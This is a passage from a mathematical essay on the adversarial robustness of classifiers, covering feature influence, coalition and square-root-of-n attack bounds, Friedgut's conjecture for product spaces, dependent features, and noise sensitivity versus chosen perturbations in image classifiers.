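A single coalition that must work for almost all inputs may need up to order $n/\log n$ features. With a million features, the per-input adversary needs at most about 820 flips, while $n/\log n$ is about 72,000. This gap is between the worst cases for each adversary, and it widens as $n$ grows. Against majority, the numbers of features the two adversaries need differ only by a factor of about two, as Filmus's bribery example showed.

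The adversary does not need to see the whole input first. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an attack in which the adversary goes through the features in order, sees the honest value of each one, and decides whether to replace it without knowing the later values. It still needs only order $\sqrt n$ changes to turn a constant probability of success into near certainty. In a coin-flipping protocol, this corresponds to taking over players after hearing what they were about to announce.

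The fixed coalition is therefore weak because it must commit to the same features for every input. An adversary that can respond to the input as it arrives has the $\sqrt n$ advantage, even if it can't see what comes next.

### Small influences do not make a classifier robust

An adversary that sees the input first can attack a tribes function with 710 blocks of ten features far more easily than a majority of 7,101 features. Tribes looks safer if judged by influence alone, because each of its features has influence 0.00098, about a tenth of what it would have in the majority.

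To change the output of tribes, the adversary completes a block that is one feature short or, if some blocks are already complete, breaks each of them. There are usually only one or two. For majority, the adversary must overturn the margin, which is typically dozens of votes.

| Flips allowed | Inputs whose output can change: tribes | Inputs whose output can change: majority of 7,101 |
|---|---|---|
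| 1 | 85% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 97% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 5.7% |
| 29 | over 99.99% | 51% |
| 109 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The median number of flips is 1 for tribes and 29 for majority. The averages are 1.2 and 34.

No balanced function is more robust against prediction change than majority. With an odd number of features, both of majority's classes are Hamming balls, so by Harper's theorem any other exactly balanced function has at least as many inputs within $r$ flips of the opposite class, for every $r$. Yet majority has the largest total influence of any monotone function.

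A function can have higher total influence than another and still be more robust to a single flip. Total influence counts the edges of the cube that join the two classes, while robustness to one flip depends on how many inputs those edges touch. With three features, majority has six such edges, and they touch six of the eight inputs. The function $f(x)=x_1$ has only four, but they touch all eight inputs. With many features, majority's edges touch only the small fraction of inputs where the vote is nearly tied, whereas tribes has far fewer edges between the classes but they touch most of the cube.

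An audit showing that no feature has influence above 0.001 is useful for assessing an adversary who controls one fixed feature, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks by an adversary who chooses which features to change after seeing each input.

### What if the flips change the true label?

The comparison between tribes and majority counts every change in prediction, including changes that are correct. If tribes is the true labelling and the classifier computes it exactly, one flip can change the prediction on 85% of inputs, but every new prediction is right, so this sensitivity is not a defect in the classifier.

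Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make the same point using human labels. Take images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels, and any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For every $c>0$, less than a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class keep their label under every change to at most $2+cn\sqrt h$ channel values. (Here $h$ and $c$ are numbers, not the classifier and the true label.) For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing at most 633 of the 150,528 channel values is enough to move more than 99% of the images out of such a class.

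The bound applies to any labelling, so Dai and Gifford imagine a person labelling images, while a computer ensures that repeated images get the same label. Most possible images look like static, and the person leaves them unlabelled. Changing a few hundred channel values must then be enough to turn nearly any labelled image into one that the person would label differently or not at all. The count gives every possible image equal weight, so it has little bearing on photographs. But it shows that a prediction-change bound of this kind isn't enough to prove that a classifier is faulty, since a correct labelling would have the same property. It also shows that people can notice a change even when it affects few pixels.

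The error-region definition addresses the objection by comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the new input. If the flips change the label and the classifier's answer changes to match, the attack has failed. The $\sqrt n$ bound still holds under this stricter test because its proof uses only the size of the set on which $h$ and $c$ disagree. The bound does not apply to a perfect classifier, for which this set is empty.

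An adversary can cause an error without achieving what it wants. Suppose a spam filter's only mistakes are legitimate emails that it flags as spam. Under the error-region definition, an adversary can succeed on almost any spam email by turning it into a legitimate one that the filter wrongly blocks, but this doesn't help a spammer. Diochnos and colleagues mention a stronger definition, from other work, that requires both $h(x')\neq c(x')$ and $h(x')\neq c(x)$. With two classes, this means the true label must stay the same. Under the stronger definition, no attack on a spam email can succeed against this filter.

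If the filter makes both kinds of mistake, however, the $\sqrt n$ bound extends to the stronger definition. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and missed spam and wrongly flagged legitimate mail each make up 0.5% of all inputs. Applying the bound to each kind of error separately shows that at least 99% of inputs are within 246 flips of missed spam, and at least 99% are within 246 flips of wrongly flagged legitimate mail. At least 98% of inputs are therefore within 246 flips of both, so they are that close to an error with the same true label as the original.

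So an ordinary classifier is still vulnerable in this model, despite the objection. The theorem guarantees that the altered email is still spam and gets through, but not that it still advertises the same product, so the spammer may not be satisfied.

### Finding the flips

The bound of Diochnos and colleagues shows that a nearby error exists but gives no efficient way to find it. Trying every set of 117 features out of 10,000 would mean checking about $10^{275}$ inputs. Diochnos and colleagues left open whether an efficient adversary could find an error that close. If none could, the difficulty of the search might protect classifiers, as it protects encrypted messages.

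Later in 2018, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody removed most of that hope in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* For independent features and a constant initial error rate, they gave a polynomial-time black-box attack that changes only order $\sqrt n$ features. Etesami and colleagues then extended the result to much rarer errors. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the attack may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, their algorithm changes order $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\varepsilon\delta)}$ features and takes time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Up to a constant factor, no attack can guarantee fewer changes.

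The algorithm relies on a version of influence. At each feature, it uses the probability that the input will end up in the error region if the remaining features are random, given the values settled so far. It changes the feature if doing so would raise that probability by a large enough factor. Recomputing influence at each step for one particular input is enough to guide an attack, even though influence averaged over all inputs is a poor guide to robustness.

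To recognise errors, the adversary in this attack must be able to look up both the true label and the classifier's answer for any input it chooses. Etesami and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm of this general kind has to ask about inputs that are not close to the original. A spammer would therefore need reliable labels for many emails quite unlike the one it wants to send. Polynomial time can also be far too long in practice, so although these results rule out a general defence based on computational hardness, they don't provide a practical attack on any particular filter.

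These bounds apply whether or not a classifier was trained honestly, but a malicious trainer can make it vulnerable to far smaller changes to the input.

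## Do the bounds hold when features are not independent fair bits?

Real features are seldom independent fair bits. Pixels have many grey levels, most words are absent from most emails, and neighbouring sensors often give similar readings. Versions of the coalition bound and the $\sqrt n$ bound still hold for independent features, whatever values they take, but both adversaries can fail when features are strongly dependent.

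### Features with many values

When a feature has more than two values, flipping it could mean changing it to any of several others. *The influence of variables in product spaces* (Bourgain, Kahn and colleagues, 1992) therefore defines the influence of feature $i$ as the probability, with all the other features drawn at random, that some value of feature $i$ gives +1 and another gives −1. For fair bits, this is the usual definition.

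Every balanced function of $n$ independent features has a feature with influence of order $\log n/n$ or more. The constant doesn't depend on how many values a feature can take, and the features can even be real numbers between 0 and 1. *Influence in Product Spaces* (Grimmett, Janson and Norris, 2012) extends the inequality to independent features of any kind.

A large influence in this sense can be much less useful to an adversary than it would be with fair bits. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 999, and the output is +1 exactly when no feature is 0. The probability of +1 is $0.999^{1000}$, or 36.8%. A feature can decide the output whenever the other 999 are non-zero, so every feature also has influence of about 36.8%.

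An adversary who controls one feature can force −1 on every input by setting that feature to 0. To get +1, the adversary needs every feature outside the coalition to be non-zero. A coalition of 100 features raises the probability of +1 only to 40.6%, and reaching 95% takes 949 of the 1,000 features. But an adversary who sees the input first can get +1 on 98% of inputs by changing at most three features, because a typical input contains about one zero.

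The 1992 paper also claimed that a coalition of order $n/\log n$ features can almost always keep the output open, as it can with bits. This example refutes the claim, and a version of the example appears in the same paper. Friedgut recalls finding the mistake as a first-year graduate student, the evening before he was due to present the paper to a seminar.

The mistake was to assume that the iteration for bits also works for features with more than two values. In a monotone function of fair bits, fixing a variable at +1 raises the probability of +1 by as much as fixing it at −1 lowers it. With more values, the rise and the fall still add up to the influence, but they can be very unequal. In the example, fixing a feature at a non-zero value raises the probability of +1 by 0.04 percentage points, while fixing it at 0 lowers the probability by 36.8 points. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani point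 out that taking the larger change at each step doesn't help either, because one step may raise the probability of +1 and the next may lower it.

Other definitions of influence give different answers. Keller (2011), in *On the influences of variables on boolean functions in product spaces*, found several in use and proposed a family that includes them all. One alternative is the probability that redrawing a feature at random changes the output. In the example, this probability is 0.07% for each feature, about a ninth of $\log n/n$, and the gap widens as $n$ grows, so the 1992 theorem is false under this definition.

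The stronger result still holds for grey levels. We can write a pixel with 256 equally likely levels as eight fair bits and apply the corollary for bits. Controlling a pixel controls all its bits, so $O(n/\log n)$ pixels are still enough to force either output of a balanced classifier. But the bound becomes up to eight times larger, and it was already weak at realistic sizes. With $n$ values per feature, this approach produces so many bits that the bound is no longer smaller than $n$.

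### Rare features

Two-valued features can behave in the same way if one value is rare. Suppose a spam filter flags an email when it contains any of 1,000 blacklisted words, and each word appears independently in one email in 1,000. The filter flags 63% of emails. Adding one blacklisted word gets any email flagged, but an adversary who must choose in advance which words to control needs 949 of them to keep 95% of emails unflagged.

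In 2004, Friedgut conjectured that for every function of $n$ independent features and every $\varepsilon>0$, some coalition of features can force at least one output $b$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The coalition's share of the features should vanish as $n$ grows, no matter how many values each feature can take.

*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) proves this for independent bits with any biases, using a coalition of $O(n\log\log n/\log n)$ features, and extends it to classifiers with any fixed number of classes. The extension is easy for fair bits, because the adversary can pick a class and treat all the others as one. With biased bits, the function determines which output the coalition can force. That output may be only "one of the other classes", in which case the adversary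 still has to narrow it down.

Their proof splits the features by whether the less common value has probability above or below $1/\log n$. An argument like Kahn, Kalai and Linial's works for features above this threshold. For features below it, they draw about $(10/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ random inputs and put every feature that takes its rare value in at least one of them into the coalition. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, this coalition can force some output on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

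The second step does not require the features to be independent. Suppose a spam filter checks for a million possible words, and the average email contains 100 of them. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the adversary collects about 600 random emails, which contain at most about 60,000 different words, or 6% of the vocabulary. By controlling whether those words are present, the adversary could force one of the filter's two answers on at least 95% of emails, even though words in real emails are strongly correlated. This may not help a spammer, because the answer the adversary can force might be "spam".

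### The proof of Friedgut's conjecture

In a September 2026 preprint, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved the full conjecture with a coalition of $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ features. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the constant does not depend on how many values a feature can take. The sorting argument for bits extends to features with many values, so we can assume that raising a feature's value never lowers the output.

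The adversary first tries to force −1. Let $\delta=c\sqrt{\log n}/n$, for a small constant $c$. As long as holding some feature at its lowest value would raise the probability of −1 by at least $\delta$, the adversary adds that feature to the coalition and holds it there. Each step raises this probability by at least $\delta$, so there are at most $1/\delta$ steps, which is of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. If the probability of +1 falls to $\varepsilon$, the coalition forces −1.

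Otherwise, the process stops because no remaining feature would gain $\delta$. The possible gains of the remaining features then sum to at most $n\delta=c\sqrt{\log n}$. The main step of the proof shows that when this total is $\tau$, some coalition of at most $e^{C\tau^2}$ features can force +1, where $C$ depends only on $\varepsilon$. If $c$ is small enough, this is at most $\sqrt n$ features. The adversary can release the features it was holding at their lowest values, which can only make +1 more likely.

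In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the adversary finishes at the first step by holding one feature at 0, which forces −1. Suppose instead that the output is +1 if any feature has its highest value. Holding one feature at its lowest value gains almost nothing, and the possible gains add up to only about 0.37, however large $n$ is. So for large enough $n$, the adversary immediately stops trying to force −1, and it can force +1 by setting one feature to its highest value.

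To prove the main step, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani replace each feature with a long row of independent bits, each on with a tiny probability $p$. They assign a value to every bit, and the feature takes the highest value among the bits that are on, or its lowest value if no bit is on. By choosing how many bits to assign to each value, they can make all the feature's values almost equally likely.

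Once the other features are fixed, the output depends at most on whether this feature reaches some threshold. That happens if at least one of the bits assigned to the threshold or a higher value is on, so the output is an OR of those bits. Redrawing a bit can change an OR only if all the other bits are off. The redraw influences of the bits therefore add up to

$$2(1-p)\Pr[\text{exactly one bit is on}]\;\le\;2\Pr[\text{at least one bit is on}].$$

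The right-hand side is twice the gain from fixing the feature at its lowest value. So if a function has little total influence towards −1, the resulting function of rare bits has low total influence.

Friedgut's junta theorem for fair bits doesn't apply directly to rare bits. The blacklist filter has a total redraw influence of only about 0.74, however many words are on the list, but no small set of words is enough to predict its answer. *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) explains that for rare bits, low total influence implies only a weaker structure called a pseudo-junta. In a pseudo-junta, the features that matter can vary from input to input, but their average number is small. For the blacklist filter, these are the blacklisted words that appear in the email, about one on average.

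Hamed Hatami proved in *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) that every function of rare bits with low total influence is close to a pseudo-junta. Consequently, if such a function is monotone and returns +1 with probability at least $\varepsilon$, fixing a small set of bits makes it return +1 with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The size of this set depends on the total influence and $\varepsilon$, but not on the number of bits or how rare they are. Each bit belongs to one original feature, so the adversary needs at most as many features as bits.

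Hatami's exponential bound on the average number of relevant bits has a constant of $10^{10}$ in the exponent. With a constant that large, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani's coalition bound would be smaller than $n$ only if $n$ had billions of digits.

### A shorter proof with a better bound

Within weeks, Friedgut posted a simpler proof that reduces the coalition to $O(n/(\varepsilon\log n))$ features. He writes that OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra found and wrote the proof after he suggested using his junta theorem and a method from his 2004 paper, and that he edited it lightly. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani also used ChatGPT for some technical parts of their proof. Both papers are recent preprints.

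The new proof starts by changing the distribution slightly. Choose a small number $\rho$. Draw each feature as usual with probability $1-\rho$, set it to its highest value with probability $t$, and set it to its lowest value with probability $\rho-t$. As $t$ increases from 0 to $\rho$, the probability that the output is +1 increases. Its rate of increase is the sum, over all features, of the probability that changing the feature from its lowest to its highest value changes the output. This probability can't increase by more than 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to $\rho$, so for some $t$ the sum is at most $1/\rho$.

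At that $t$, the junta theorem gives an output $b$ and a set of at most $e^{A/(\rho\varepsilon)}$ features, for some constant $A$, that can force $b$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$. To apply the theorem, the proof writes each feature in binary. The probability that the $j$-th binary digit decides whether a number passes a given threshold is at most $2^{-(j-1)}$, so splitting a feature into digits at most doubles its contribution to the total influence. The proof does not need Hatami's theorem because the digits are fair bits.

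The last step returns to the original distribution. Whenever the modified distribution sets a feature to one of its two extreme values, choose the extreme that favours $b$, which can only help. A feature that takes this value with probability $\rho$ behaves exactly like a feature that the adversary recruits with probability $\rho$. The adversary therefore recruits the remaining features at random, about $\rho n$ of them, and some choice of at most $2\rho n$ recruits fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The coalition has at most

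$$e^{A/(\rho\varepsilon)}+2\rho n$$

features. With $\rho=2A/(\varepsilon\log n)$, the first term is $\sqrt n$ and the second is $4An/(\varepsilon\log n)$.

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this bound has the same order as the one for fair bits. Nobody has proved that it is optimal, and Ajtai and Linial's functions show only that some coalitions must be of order at least $n/(\log n)^2$. For near-certain control, the new bound is much larger than the earlier one, because it grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Friedgut's proof takes $A$ to be at least 1, and even with $A = 1$, the stated bound for 95% control is smaller than $n$ only when there are more than $10^{43}$ features. The theorem answers the question asymptotically, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a classifier of realistic size.

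### Features that repeat one another

Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of 10,001 two-valued features, and half of all inputs are entirely +1s while the other half are entirely −1s. An adversary who changes 5,000 features cannot change the output, whether it chooses them in advance or after seeing the input. So neither the coalition bound nor the $\sqrt n$ bound on changing a prediction holds for all distributions.

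Diochnos and colleagues' bound assumes that the classifier already makes some errors. The classifier in this example makes none, but we can change the example so that it does. Let 1% of inputs follow one particular pattern with 5,001 features at +1 and 5,000 at −1. The classifier answers +1 on that pattern. Suppose the true label there is −1, and the classifier is right about every other possible input. Its error rate is now 1%, but the remaining 99% of inputs are at least 5,000 flips from the only input it gets wrong. With independent fair bits, 234 flips would have been enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

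Here the majority vote works like an error-correcting code that repeats the same bit many times. Repetition makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it. A classifier that reads only the first feature is equally accurate on natural inputs, but an adversary can change its answer by flipping that feature.

Weaker repetition gives partial protection. Suppose 9,999 features form 101 independent groups of 99 identical copies. An adversary who sees the input must change 347 features to overturn a majority vote on a median input, compared with 34 if all the features were independent. In general, with $n$ features in $m$ independent groups, the number is of order $n/\sqrt m$, which grows from $\sqrt n$ when $m=n$ towards order $n$ as the groups become fewer and larger.

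### Weakly dependent features

Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025), in *Influences in Mixing Measures*, recover both of Kahn, Kalai and Linial's results when the dependence is weak enough. They consider features on a graph, where each feature depends directly on only a limited number of neighbours and changing one feature never changes an input's probability by more than a constant factor. Their crucial assumption is that if we repeatedly pick a feature and redraw it given the current values of the others, the distribution of the result soon barely depends on the starting point. Precisely, this process must satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which is equivalent to hypercontractivity.

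Under these conditions, every balanced function has a feature with influence of order $\log n/n$ or more. If the function is monotone and its features are two-valued, a coalition of $O(n/\log n)$ features can also force +1 with high probability. Reversing the roles of the two values gives the same result for −1.

The Ising model from physics shows what happens when the dependence becomes too strong. Its features sit on a grid and take the values +1 and −1, and the probability of an input is proportional to

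$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i\sim j}x_ix_j\Big),$$

where the sum is over neighbouring pairs. A larger $\beta$ makes neighbours more likely to agree. Below a critical value of $\beta$, the theorem applies and both bounds hold. Above it, in two or more dimensions, a typical input is either mostly +1 or mostly −1, and the redrawing process takes extremely long to move from one kind to the other.

For a majority vote above the critical value, both bounds fail almost as badly as they do for identical features. On a two-dimensional grid of side $L$, each feature's influence is exponentially small in $L$. A coalition containing a vanishing share of the features raises the probability of its preferred output above 50% by only an exponentially small amount.

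In this model, each feature is nonetheless substantially correlated with the majority, and learning that a modest number of randomly chosen features are all +1 makes it almost certain that the majority is +1. Forcing those features to be +1 would have almost no effect on the majority, because the other features would stay as they were. An auditor therefore can't use correlation to measure influence here, even if the classifier is monotone. For example, a few sensors can predict an alarm almost perfectly even though an intruder who controls them can hardly affect it.

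### Do images behave like the theoretical distributions?

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises results that use concentration of measure to show that small adversarial changes are unavoidable for uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres, balls and cubes. In these spaces, dividing the inputs into a few classes of reasonable size always leaves most inputs close to another class. This property is harder to establish for photographs or recorded voices.

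Diochnos and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover such data. They describe results for the uniform distribution as first steps, and hope these results will help explain the limits of robustness on practical data sets. A generative model, which produces realistic data from simple random numbers, might extend the theorem. If the random numbers are concentrated and the model is smooth, a small change in the numbers produces a small change in the data, and the theorem also applies to the generated data.

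In the simple case of the 101 groups of identical features, 101 fair bits generate all 9,999 features, and each bit affects 99 of them. Harper's theorem for 101 bits implies that an adversary can get either output of any exactly balanced classifier on 95% of inputs by changing at most nine bits, and therefore at most 891 features. If all the features were independent, the limit would be about 82 features. If a single bit generates every feature, the argument gives no useful bound, because changing that bit changes the whole input.

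*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that earlier theoretical papers had not tested their assumptions on real data. It also argues that the main theorem about generative models requires examples from different classes to be close together in the space of random numbers. If so, the theorem would not apply to images whose classes form separate pieces.

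Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to settle the question by measurement. They wanted to find, among all sets that contain at least, say, 1% of a distribution, the one whose neighbourhood contains the least probability. The probability outside that neighbourhood is the highest robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least 1% could achieve. No counterpart of Harper's theorem identifies this set for images, so they searched for it using samples from standard image data sets, with a method that they proved converges to the true value.

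They found that the limit was far above the robustness of the best classifiers then available and, according to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), concluded that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched only sets on one side of a flat boundary, which improved the estimates and strengthened the conclusion.

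This is good evidence that the uniform case is a poor model of why image classifiers fail. But the measurements use the Euclidean size of a change or the largest change to any single pixel, so they don't directly test the $\sqrt n$ bound on the number of pixels changed. A finite sample may also misrepresent a distribution with thousands of dimensions, even if the method eventually converges, a concern raised in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*.

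*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes some contrary evidence from an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Robustness dropped suddenly as the allowed change grew, as it would under concentration, although the digits may not satisfy the relevant theorem's assumptions. A sudden drop could also have other causes, so it is weaker evidence than a direct estimate of concentration.

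Critics of the inevitability results argue that natural data occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated. This means that most of the class lies within a very small volume, which is almost the opposite of the word's earlier sense. The identical features are an extreme example, because each class is a single point. Inputs spread evenly over the whole cube cannot have this structure.

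Two classes can each occupy little space and still lie next to each other, so small volume alone doesn't guarantee robustness. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore distinguishes localised distributions, which violate the assumptions of the inevitability theorems, from strongly localised ones, whose classes are also well separated. Only strong localisation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, and checking for it in natural images is generally intractable. If images are localised but we can't tell whether their classes are well separated, we can't determine from the theory whether a robust image classifier is possible.

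## Does stability under random noise protect against an adversary?

A classifier can be stable under random noise and still be easy to attack. One example is a majority vote of 10,001 binary features. If each feature flips at random with probability 1%, about 100 flip, and the output changes on about 6% of inputs. An adversary who sees the input and chooses which 100 features to flip can change the output on 95% of inputs. Averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input can help defend against such attacks, but the guarantees cover only small changes to the input, and the averaging can reduce accuracy.

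### Noise sensitivity

Let $y$ be a copy of $x$ in which each bit has flipped independently with probability $\delta$. The noise sensitivity of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=\Pr[f(x)\ne f(y)].$$

The product $f(x)f(y)$ is 1 when the outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is $1-2\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]$. That average is also $\mathbb E[f(x)\,T_\rho f(x)]$, where $T_\rho$ is the noise operator and $\rho=1-2\delta$. Since $T_\rho$ multiplies the coefficient of each set $S$ by $\rho^{|S|}$,

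$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\sum_S(1-2\delta)^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2.$$

The sum on the right is the noise stability of $f$. A function is sensitive to noise if most of its weight is on large sets. An exactly balanced function has no weight on the empty set, so its noise stability is at most $1-2\delta$ and its noise sensitivity is at least $\delta$. A function equal to a single variable has noise sensitivity exactly $\delta$. Parity has all its weight on the largest set, so its noise sensitivity is the highest possible for small $\delta$.

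For a majority of many features, the vote totals of $x$ and $y$ are approximately jointly normal with correlation $1-2\delta$. The probability that they have opposite signs is

$$\mathrm{NS}_\delta[\mathrm{Maj}_n]\approx\frac2\pi\arcsin\sqrt\delta .$$

| Function | Outputs changed by 1% noise | Outputs changed by 10% noise | Inputs on which one chosen flip changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable | 1% | 10% | 100% |
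| Majority of 3 | 1.5% | 14% | 75% |
| Majority of 10,001 | 6.4% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Tribes, 710 blocks of 10 | 6.4% | 36% | 85% |
| Parity of 10,001 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Stability under random noise doesn't rule out a weakness to an adversary. The function that outputs a single variable is the most stable under noise, yet flipping that variable always changes the output. A test with 1% noise could hardly distinguish tribes from majority, although a single chosen flip can change the output of tribes on about fifty times as many inputs as it can for majority. Noise can still expose a weakness, because an adversary could always make the same flips that the noise made.

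### Why chosen flips do more

The vote total over 10,001 fair bits has a standard deviation of 100, and each flip moves it by 2. A hundred random flips mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 20. An adversary who makes all 100 flips in the same direction moves it by 200, enough to overturn any lead of up to 199 votes. The lead is that small on 95% of inputs, whereas the random flips change the majority only when the vote was nearly tied. Even noise that flips 42% of all bits changes the majority on only 45% of inputs.

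The gap widens as the number of features grows. In the table below, the number of flips is always about $\sqrt n$, and the fixed coalition sets that many features to +1.

| Features | Flips or controlled features | Outputs changed by random flips | Outputs changed by a fixed coalition | Outputs changed by a per-input adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 100 | 6.4% | 34% | 95% |
| About 1 million | 1,000 | 2.0% | 34% | 95% |
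| About 100 million | 10,000 | 0.6% | 34% | 95% |

Other linear classifiers are stable under noise too. In *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*, Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues (2018) prove that if a classifier outputs the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$, noise at rate $\delta$ changes its output with probability at most of order $\delta^{1/2^d}$. This is $\sqrt\delta$ for a linear classifier and $\delta^{1/4}$ for one that also uses pairs of features. The bound does not depend on the number of features $n$, whereas the share of fair bits that a per-input adversary needs to change shrinks as $n$ grows.

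### Majority is stablest

Suppose a designer wants a balanced classifier that is as stable as possible under noise but doesn't depend heavily on any one feature. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that the designer can do essentially no better than majority. For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a threshold $\tau>0$ such that if $f$ is exactly balanced and every influence is at most $\tau$, then

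$$\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2\;\le\;\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho+\varepsilon .$$

The first term on the right is the limit of majority's noise stability as the number of features grows. So at 1% noise, a balanced function whose influences are all small enough changes its output on at least about 6.4% of inputs.

The statement would be false without the condition on influences, since a function equal to a single variable changes on only 1% of inputs. The proof also needs the condition. Mossel and colleagues replace the bits in the Fourier expansion with normally distributed variables, and show that this barely alters the distribution of the result when every influence is small and the polynomial has low degree or has had some noise applied to it. The replacement fails for a single variable, which takes only the values ±1 and so is far from normally distributed. Once the variables are normal, by a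 theorem of Christer Borell, the most stable sets are those on one side of a flat boundary, which correspond to majority votes.

*Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that functions with small influences come close to the bound only if they are close to weighted majorities. The designer's two requirements therefore lead to something like a weighted vote, which is still vulnerable to an adversary who makes many small changes in the same direction.

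Mossel and colleagues also proved a conjecture known as "It Ain't Over Till It's Over". Suppose each feature of a random input is revealed with probability, say, 90%. If $f$ is balanced and all its influences are small enough, the revealed features almost never determine the output. An adversary who controls the hidden 10% can therefore get either output on nearly every input, provided they see the revealed features first. So when every feature has little influence, an adversary doesn't have to choose its coalition carefully. The tribes function with 7,100 features is too small to show the full effect, since an adversary who controls a random 9% of its features can get either output only about 80% of the time.

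### Small influences and sensitivity to noise

A function can be unstable under random noise even when no single feature has much influence. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm proved in 1999 that if the sum of the squared influences, $Q$, tends to zero along a sequence of functions, then at any fixed noise rate the correlation between the output on the original input and the output on its noisy copy also tends to zero.

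Each of majority's $n$ influences is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which tends to zero, but the sum of their squares, $Q$, stays at about 0.64 however large $n$ is, so majority is not a counterexample. For tribes, $Q$ is of order $(\log n)^2/n$, which tends to zero.

Keller and Kindler (2018), in *Quantitative Relation Between Noise Sensitivity and Influences*, turned the theorem into an explicit bound. For outputs 0 and 1 and $W=Q/4$,

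$$\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),f(y)]\;\le\;20\,W^{2C\delta},$$

for a constant $C>0.234$. Their proof shows that if $W$ is small, little weight can be on sets of any given small size $d$. The weight on such sets is at most of order $W(\log(d/W))^{d-1}$, with a constant that depends on $d$. Most of the variance is therefore on large sets, which noise removes.

The bound is the best possible up to a constant factor in the exponent, but it is useful only for functions with an enormous number of features. The covariance of two such outputs is at most 1/4, so at 1% noise the bound adds nothing until $W$ is below about $10^{-406}$, which for tribes means more than $10^{400}$ features. Tribes becomes sensitive to noise at smaller sizes than this, but its sensitivity grows slowly with the number of features. With blocks of 20, which require 14.5 million features, 1% noise changes the output on 12% of inputs.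 Blocks of 100 would raise this to 36% but would require about $10^{32}$ features.

The theorem can also fail for rare features. Keller and Kindler give the example of a random network in which each possible link is present with a small probability, chosen so that a triangle may or may not appear. The function that indicates whether the network contains a triangle has small influences but is stable, because a triangle has only three links and weak noise usually leaves all three in place. A filter that looks for rare combinations of three words could be stable for the same reason, even though an adversary can defeat it by deleting one word from each combination present.

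### Image classifiers under random and chosen changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and adversarial perturbations on trained neural networks. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length, so a small one can alter every pixel slightly. They trained networks on three image collections, each to distinguish one pair of classes. They perturbed each correctly classified image in the direction that most increased the network's error and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the answer. To each image they attacked successfully, they then applied 2,000 random perturbations, up to several times as long as the adversarial one. They also tested two ready-made networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

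| Images | Test accuracy | Correctly classified images with a successful attack | Of these, changed by any of 2,000 random perturbations up to 5 times as long | The same, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
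| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems. The last column overstates the effect of noise, because one success in 2,000 attempts is enough to count. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 longest perturbations changed the answer, and for one of an aeroplane, only four did.

Sutton and colleagues explain the gap with a simple geometric model. Suppose an input with $n$ values is at distance $a$ from a flat decision boundary, and we add a random perturbation of length at most $b$, where $b\ge a$. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most

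$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{a^2}{b^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The reason is that random changes mostly cancel, as in the majority vote. A random perturbation's component towards the boundary is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$ of its length.

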